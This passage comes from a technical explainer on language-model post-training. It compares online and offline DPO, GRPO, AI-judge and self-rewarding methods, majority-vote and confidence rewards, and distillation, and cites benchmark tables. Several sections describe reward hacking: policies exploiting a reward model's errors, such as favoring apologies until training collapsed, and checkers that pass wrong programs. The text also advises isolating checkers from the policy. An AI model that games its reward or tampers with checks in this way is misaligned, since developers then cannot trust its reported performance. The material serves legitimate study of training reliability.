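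3. Compare the checker with a stricter one. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count closely predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The company could run each query on a second database with different orders. If lucky matches are independent, that would cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.25%, and the wrong share of rewarded queries from 31% to about 2%.
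4. Submit answers that should never pass, such as an empty response or a query that always returns 0. The second would pass every task whose expected result is 0, so those tasks need different test data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is winding down, also advises making tasks hard to guess.
5. Run the checker where the policy cannot change the database, the expected results or the checking program.
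6. For a rubric, have two experts grade the same replies independently. If they disagree, rewrite the criteria before blaming the judge. Split criteria that contain more than one requirement, add penalties for false or irrelevant content, and compare the training judge with a stronger one on the same replies.
7. Score some of the 5,000 existing preference pairs with rubrics written for their prompts. Where the rejected reply gets the higher score, find out whether the annotator, the judge or the rubric is at fault.
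8. Set aside tasks and a stricter check that training never uses, and decide how often to run them. If the training reward keeps rising while the stricter score stalls or falls, stop the run and read the answers that pass.

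## Training on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples

GRPO trains on responses that the current policy has just written, while DPO usually trains on responses collected beforehand, so comparing the two changes both the loss and the freshness of the responses. The same problem affects older comparisons of DPO with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites two such studies, Xu et al. (2024) and Ivison et al. (2024). Both concluded that online methods can reach better results but need more compute and are less stable. Other work it cites found that running DPO on fresh samples closes much, but not all, of its gap with PPO, so part of PPO's apparent advantage came from its data.

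### Getting new responses judged

In online training, the company's checker can judge new queries, and a reward model fitted to the 5,000 comparisons can judge new replies to product questions. Each of the checker's verdicts adds information, because nobody knew beforehand whether that query would return 1,284. The reward model's scores add no information about annotators' preferences beyond what the 5,000 comparisons contained, however many new replies it scores. This makes it harder to explain why fresh samples should help when a reward model judges them.

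### Online and semi-online DPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

Suppose the policy writes four replies about recovering a deleted dashboard, and the reward model scores them 1.8, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2. The first becomes the preferred response, the last becomes the rejected one, and the middle two go unused. A checker that only passes or fails responses cannot rank them this way, so Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct response with a random wrong one. If all the responses passed or all failed, they skipped the prompt.

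Semi-online DPO runs the same loop but refreshes less often, so the developer can generate all the responses for the updates between refreshes in parallel. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) used this version to design proteins because full online training needs much more computing infrastructure. It also made sampling more random during training to get more varied pairs.

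The developer must also decide whether to update the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, warn against replacing it with the latest policy after each round. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the better response with probability 73%. If each round's best policy becomes the next reference model, that probability rises to 88% after the second round and 95% after the third. It stays at 73% if the original reference model is kept.

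Lanchantin and colleagues had the opposite problem in mathematics, where keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to become very short and less accurate. The reward may explain the difference, since always writing a reward model's favorite response can do more harm than always writing what a reliable checker accepts.

### Comparing the two losses on equally fresh data

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with DPO at several refresh rates. Even the offline DPO run used the model's own responses, all generated before training began. The math problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The table gives average accuracy over 50 sampled solutions per test problem.

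| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, while the four methods with fresher samples gained 9.8 to 11.5. The differences among those four are too small to rank them, since the standard errors on Math500 are more than a point. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. Changing the loss made little difference, whether by pairing every correct response with every wrong one or by also adding the GRPO loss to this grouped version of DPO.

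For instruction following, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, with its correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts. Two versions of GPT-4 served as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
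|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The original table appears to swap the headings of the two middle columns, which here follow the paper's later table of results.

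Fresh samples helped more here than in mathematics. Online DPO beat GRPO in three columns and did worse in the fourth. GRPO also beat online DPO by 1.52% in Meta's test with real chatbot users, so neither loss is consistently better. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for this task, perhaps because 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts.

Training also made responses to chat prompts longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the researchers selected the final models by a length-adjusted score. In mathematics, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied in every run except offline DPO, where the researchers' measurement could have missed the change. The study used only one starting model.

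### Training on queries and chat together

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train on both mathematics and chat. The checker scored the mathematics answers, and the reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
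| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score by 12.4 points. Training on chat after mathematics erased everything the model had gained in mathematics. Mixing both tasks in each batch kept nearly all of that gain and gave higher chat scores than training on chat alone. But the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts, compared with 1,000 in the chat-only run, so the extra data may explain some of the higher chat scores. For the company, these results favor mixing queries and product questions, or at least training on the queries last.

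### Why fresh samples help

A fixed dataset contains mistakes that some model made in the past. As the policy changes, it can start making mistakes that are not in the data, and offline training cannot correct them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a system whose output must follow a strict format. Offline DPO with a low $\beta$ broke the format. GRPO produced correctly formatted output for every test prompt, even without a KL penalty, because each malformed output immediately received a reward of −1. The two methods again differ in both loss and data, but the explanation applies equally to online DPO.

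Kim and colleagues formalize this argument. Each round brings the policy closer to the best policy, so the next comparisons provide more information about the choices that still matter. In their simplified model, reducing the remaining error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many comparisons if all the responses come from the starting policy, but only a few more rounds of the same size with fresh samples.

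They tested the prediction by training Pythia-1.4B to summarize Reddit posts. One version trained for five rounds on fresh pairs, and the other made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The version with fresh pairs made large gains, while the other soon stopped improving and got worse after its first pass. In a protein study, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), the advantage of fresh samples appeared only with enough feedback. Online and offline DPO did about equally well with 100 scored samples. With 1,000, online DPO scored 0.708 on a measure of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

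An earlier experiment suggests that covering the right responses is not enough. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) relabeled four datasets with an 11-billion-parameter model that stood in for human preferences. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, both online and offline. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons.

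Next, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This policy saw the same responses with the same labels, yet on three of the four datasets most of the gap remained. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. Pairs written by a finished online policy did not help the offline policy, even though they were much better than the originals. So the timing of a response in training seemed to matter as much as its content.

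Tang and colleagues also found that online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but were worse at ranking them. The online policies ranked the stored pairs correctly less than 50% of the time, compared with 60 to 70% for the offline policies. A falling offline DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are improving.

None of this fully explains why online training does better when the judge is a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that offline and online training should then produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent the same preferences. But when they trained Pythia models to summarize, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with the same loss and settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired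 the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. One online round also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

They tested several explanations:

- **Extra samples make training easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the result.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The online round still helped when every training pair came from a single model.
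- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text.** They did, but they were also better at judging held-out pairs of the familiar kind, so this does not explain where the difference begins.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging text is easier to learn than producing it. A reward model has to learn what a good summary looks like, while offline DPO has to learn from the same pairs which token to write at every point. Online training then looks for a policy that does well under the reward model's simpler rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

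If online training does better because judging an output is easier than producing one, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is just as hard. One test limited summaries to two words, and online DPO gained at most about 1 point. Another used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by that measure requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online DPO gained nothing there, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so there was room to improve. On ordinary summaries, the online lead stayed at 10 to 12 points for datasets of different sizes.

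This is the best-supported explanation so far for the reward-model case, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and one family of models. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that either DPO or reward-model training can perform better, depending on which of the two models is less able to represent the true preferences. The theory by Kim and colleagues assumes a different case, in which each new pair gets a label reflecting true preferences. The company's queries are close to that case because the checker supplies new information. For product questions, the benefit of fresh samples would depend more on whether judging answers is easier than writing them.

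### How much a fixed dataset can do

A model's own samples are not always the best data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on existing UltraFeedback responses or on each model's own. The same preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 score after one round.

| Starting model | Score before | Existing responses | Own responses |
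|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Only Llama-3, which had already gone through extensive post-training, did better at first when trained on its own responses. After one round of training on existing responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from a second round on existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GSM8K as model size increases. Online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but gave the largest gain of any method at 1.5 billion, where the model produced enough correct solutions to learn from.

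A stronger model can improve much less from training on another model's responses than on its own. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on a different model's responses improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, far less than DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses did.

Liu and colleagues argue that fixed data can work as well as fresh samples if the loss changes. Their "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO replace the reference model with the policy from the previous step every $k$ updates. They also keep each token's probability ratio between policy and reference model within 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, so no single token can dominate an update.

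On instruction following, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often after ordinary online training as after ordinary offline training. The humanline versions closed this gap using the same offline data, and humanline GRPO trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. In a mathematics test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, humanline GRPO matched online GRPO's accuracy of 59.3% while collecting new samples 64 times less often. Updating the reference model at every step caused collapse in this test, but updating it every 12 to 24 steps did not.

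The idea comes from prospect theory, on which KTO is based. The theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities. Liu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people misjudge a model's outputs the way they misjudge gambles. The practical results do not depend on this assumption. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from the limit on token ratios.

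The method also gave significantly worse results with the quarter of the responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probabilities, typically between about 36% and 70% per token. The company can measure these probabilities for its 5,000 comparisons before training. If its model assigns low probabilities to many of the stored replies, the company has a stronger reason to generate new ones.

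GRPO can also use older samples, with some care. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that GRPO and two related methods lost accuracy as updates per set of samples rose from 4 to 16. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates per set. GRPO's usual clipping blocked much of the learning, while with looser clipping, the model learned quickly but later collapsed.

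They traced the collapse to responses with below-average rewards. After many updates, the policy may have made an early token in such a response extremely unlikely, but GRPO keeps adjusting the later tokens, which follow a beginning the policy would no longer write. Their version drops a below-average response once the probability of any of its tokens falls below one ten-thousandth of its original value. With only four sets of samples in 4,096 updates, it matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and trained 1.53 times as fast on average. Fresh samples are therefore simpler to use, but a developer can replace many of them with old ones by controlling what the policy learns from the old samples.

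### Over-optimizing a reward model

Online training also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because the policy concentrates on the reward model's largest errors.

Suppose 1% of replies contain an unnecessary apology, and the reward model scores these replies 2 points too high but makes no other mistakes. Its average error is only 0.02 points, which a test on ordinary replies could easily miss. If all replies are otherwise equally good, the best policy under the shared objective puts apologies in 7% of replies with $\beta = 1$, in 36% with $\beta = 0.5$ and in almost all of them with $\beta = 0.1$. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had learned to favor apologies, which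 the policy exploited until training collapsed.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger one, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of many samples. Tang and colleagues found that offline training has the same problem. In their experiments, the quality of both online and offline policies rose and then fell as they moved away from the starting model, though online policies reached a higher peak. The reward signal also became less accurate during online training, as the policy's responses became less like the pairs the judge was trained on.

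To detect this decline, the company can have annotators compare some of the current policy's replies after each round and check how often the reward model's scores match their choices. If agreement drops, the company should stop, add the new comparisons to the data and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization, but with smaller gains each round.

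## Training without labels or a checker

The software company has only customers' prompts for its new product line, so it must get the training signal from another source. Developers have four main options.

| Source of the signal | What the developer supplies | What training receives | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge model | Prompts, written principles and a capable model | Preference pairs or scores | The principles and the judge's own training |
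| The policy as its own judge | Prompts, grading instructions and usually some human examples | Preference pairs | The human examples, and any ability to judge answers better than the policy writes them |
| Agreement or confidence | Prompts | A reward for each response | The probabilities the policy already assigns |
| A teacher model | Prompts and a stronger model | Example responses, or a score for each token | The teacher's training, including its labels and checkers |

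### A judge with written principles

A capable language model can compare two responses if a developer tells it what to look for. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this idea at Anthropic to train an assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior. It then criticizes its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After four such revisions per prompt, the researchers run SFT on the rewritten answers.

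In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. The judge's probabilities for the two options, rescaled to sum to 100%, become the label. If the judge gives A 60% and B 20%, with the rest on other words, the label is a 75% chance that A is better. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

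The method replaced human feedback only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had a model generate 182,831 harmlessness comparisons but kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both, and it almost never evaded a question. The test somewhat favored the assistant trained on AI labels, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Too much training made the assistant harsh or formulaic, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

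*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human labels by training one reward model on human comparisons and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than the policy. People then rated the policies trained with each reward model.

| Human raters' verdict | SFT only | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the SFT model's summaries | | 71% | 73% |
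| Preferred to the SFT model's helpful replies | | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies | 64% | 88% | 76% |

The judge's choice sometimes depended on which response came first, so the researchers asked it to compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone.

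The judge does not have to be larger than the policy. With a judge of the same size, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. In another version, the judge scored responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. When the task was writing helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time.

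A judge model can apply only information from its training or its prompt. General models are trained on many summaries and polite replies, but on nothing about the company's forecasting module. Such a judge might recognize that an explanation is clear but miss that the menu it names does not exist. The company would have to put the product's documentation in the judge's prompt, or turn the facts into rubrics for individual prompts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that judges can favor models similar to themselves and occasionally make up criteria.

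### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy to grade its own responses throughout training. They began with SFT of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of grading. A model produced the grades in those examples, but the researchers kept only the ones that agreed with human rankings. Each round then ran like semi-online DPO, with the current model in place of the reward model. The model generated four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times from 0 to 5. The response's score was the average of those grades.

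| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings | Response length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 57.7% |

Lengths are relative to the first model. The model improved at both writing and grading without new human judgments. But its answers more than doubled in length, and these AlpacaEval 2 scores aren't corrected for length, so GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of the gain. The researchers also compared answers themselves in a blind test on 50 prompts and found that the advantage over SFT grew with each round.

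Much of the model's ability to judge came from the human examples. Without the grading examples, the SFT model agreed with human rankings on only 65.1% of pairs, and with different grading instructions it agreed on 26.6%. The method also relies on answers being easier to judge than to write, which is how Swamy and colleagues explain the benefit of online training.

That advantage seems weak in mathematics, where a model that makes a mistake may well miss it when grading its own answer. GSM8K scores fell slightly here, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematical data.

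Training a model on its own judgments can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own judgments of its answers, improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base version, which had no instruction training, learned with only one of two grading prompts. However, a few lines of code could check these puzzles, so a developer would not normally need the model to judge them.

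### Majority votes

When a task has a short final answer, the most common answer among the policy's own responses can serve as the label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. It trained the policy with GRPO on 32 of the 64 responses. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

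Suppose the company did not know the correct results of its query tasks. The model writes eight queries to count the orders placed in March. The correct count is 1,284, but queries that count shipped orders instead return 1,301.

| | Queries returning 1,284 (right) | Queries returning 1,301 (wrong) | Advantage of a right query | Advantage of a wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 5 | 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
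| Majority wrong | 3 | 5 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

In the second case, training makes every correct query less likely, so the next vote favors the wrong answer even more. If each round reaches the best policy under the shared objective with $\beta = 1$, and that policy becomes the next reference model, each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e$.

| Probability of a right query | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
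|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 62.5% | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Majority wrong | 37.5% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

In practice, each round of training moves the policy only part of the way toward the winning answer. But He et al. prove that if each update makes that answer more likely and the winner never changes, the policy ends up giving it all the probability.

Taking more samples does not help when the model usually gets the answer wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because of unlucky sampling from votes that are wrong because the model's own distribution favors a wrong answer. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 5 samples is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. Those figures fall to 32%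 and 2% if the model is right only 40% of the time. Without outside information, a confident wrong majority cannot be distinguished from a right one.

One method turns votes into DPO pairs and updates the model more cautiously when a vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest other method of its kind in 24 of 30 tests, but it addresses only errors that arise by chance.

Despite this risk, Zuo and colleagues reported large gains on two competition exams and MATH-500:

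| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a vote among 64 of its answers had been before. The model had therefore done more than learn to reproduce its original votes, and its later votes improved as it did.

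On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly earned 0. The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model solved only about 13% of these problems per attempt, so giving every response a 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. When the vote is wrong, only wrong responses earn a positive reward.

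Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and 36.3% on the third. It may have done worse on the easiest problems because it failed to stop and state its answer. Its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it scored 71.2%, and its responses averaged 624 tokens.

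Sampling this many responses also takes a lot of compute. *SelectTTRL* (2026) criticizes existing methods for using similar amounts of compute on every problem, including those the model already solves reliably.

### Rewards for confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most replies to customers. A reward for confidence can score any text, because it uses only the probabilities that the model assigned while writing. He et al. compared several versions, and each failed in a different way as training continued.

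| Reward | How the program computes it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token distribution is from an even spread over all tokens, on average | Slow decline |
| Sequence probability | The product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability, or low entropy | How predictable each token was, on average | Repetitive text |

If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer 0.003%, so multiplying the probabilities favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise the average by repeating a phrase, because each further token becomes easy to predict once the repetition starts.

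### How far label-free training scales

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, using majority voting as the reward, and tested it on other problems. At first, it matched or outperformed a copy trained on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, but almost every setting eventually led to decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

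In one experiment to see what a model learns from a confidence reward, the model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it had favored at the start, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Yet training on problems where the reward mostly favored wrong answers still corrected the model's answers to two other problems, because making a model more decisive helps wherever it already leans toward the right answer.

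Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Accuracy on other tests rose even when the majority vote was almost always wrong on the 32 training problems. The researchers suspect that a small dataset changes the model only locally. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. This would explain why training directly on a small test set, as TTRL does, can be safe. These limits come from one small model, so 128 problems is not a general threshold.

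The time to collapse may help a developer choose a starting model. In seven models, the reward's accuracy fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps of majority-vote training, and the models that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary RLVR. Measuring the time to collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. A developer would still need some correct answers, or another sign of collapse, because He et al. define the reward's accuracy by comparing the reward with correct answers, although they say the method needs none.

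### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the reward contained useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Responses that earned a reward | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
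| Answers matching the starting model's majority vote | +27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The two OLMo 2 models tested improved significantly only with correct rewards. Random rewards left Llama models' scores about the same or lowered them. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. In Chaudhry's control run on Qwen3-4B-Base, random rewards lowered accuracy.

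One of several proposed explanations is GRPO's clipping, which Shao and colleagues point to in a 2026 revision of their paper. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 90% to 100% without reaching the upper limit, while the lower limit can still stop it from falling. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on these poor rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

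Memorization may also explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also describe work that finds the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is.

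Newer experiments show that neither memorized problems nor the quality of the sampled responses explains everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a version of OLMo-2-7B from the end of pretraining with one from early in the next stage, which uses more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored responses to newly generated math problems, with the same random rewards, and repeated the training 16 times for each set of responses.

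| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version started at 13.5%, so the best run made a very large gain, but the average run did not. A developer can identify the best run only by testing all of them on problems with known answers. Choosing a run by its test score therefore uses information about correctness, which the random reward does not contain.

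In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained instructions to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instructions, no run exceeded 23%. This suggests that random rewards can sometimes bring out a skill the model has but seldom uses.

A developer who tests a label-free reward should therefore repeat the run with random rewards and with a reward for format alone, and try the method on more than one model family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also compared the pre-training-run scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They think a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

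### Learning from a teacher

A stronger model can provide information that the policy lacks. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers the prompts and SFT trains the student on those answers. This is offline training, so the data has no examples of the teacher continuing from the student's own mistakes.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token in it. A common score for token $y_t$ is

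$$d_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Suppose the student names the wrong menu with a word to which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 5%. That word scores −2.30. A later word with 20% from the student and 60% from the teacher scores +1.10. GRPO would have given both words the same advantage.

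The sum of these scores over a response, averaged over the student's responses, equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$. The method therefore optimizes the shared objective with no reward and with the teacher as the reference model. Outperforming the teacher does not improve this objective, and the student learns the teacher's errors along with its skills. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and the calculation is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens.

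In 2026, several developers began using this method to combine specialist models. Lambert's December lecture describes three stages. The developer first builds a shared model with SFT, then trains a separate specialist for each domain with older methods such as reinforcement learning, and finally uses multi-teacher on-policy distillation to train one student on scores from all the specialists. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the method and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. In an earlier talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three.

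The approach avoids the problem Lanchantin and colleagues had when training on chat after mathematics erased the gains in mathematics. The company could train one specialist on queries with its checker and another on its 5,000 comparisons, then use each to score the student on prompts from that specialist's task. The method's wide adoption suggests that it works in large projects, but does not show that a small company would do better with it than by training on both tasks in one run.

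For the forecasting module, a stronger general model used as a teacher writes better explanations, but like a judge, it lacks information about the new menus unless someone gives it the documentation.

### When to collect labels instead

None of these studies compared label-free training with training on a few hundred human labels or demonstrations, so the choice between them rests on indirect evidence. Collecting human labels or demonstrations seems like the better first step in four situations.

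- **The task depends on facts the model has not seen.** Votes and confidence can only strengthen what is already there. Two hundred replies written by someone who knows the forecasting module would add the missing facts.
- **The most common answer is often wrong.** An expert can answer 200 prompts and compare the results with the model's votes. If lopsided votes are often wrong, label-free training will probably entrench those errors.
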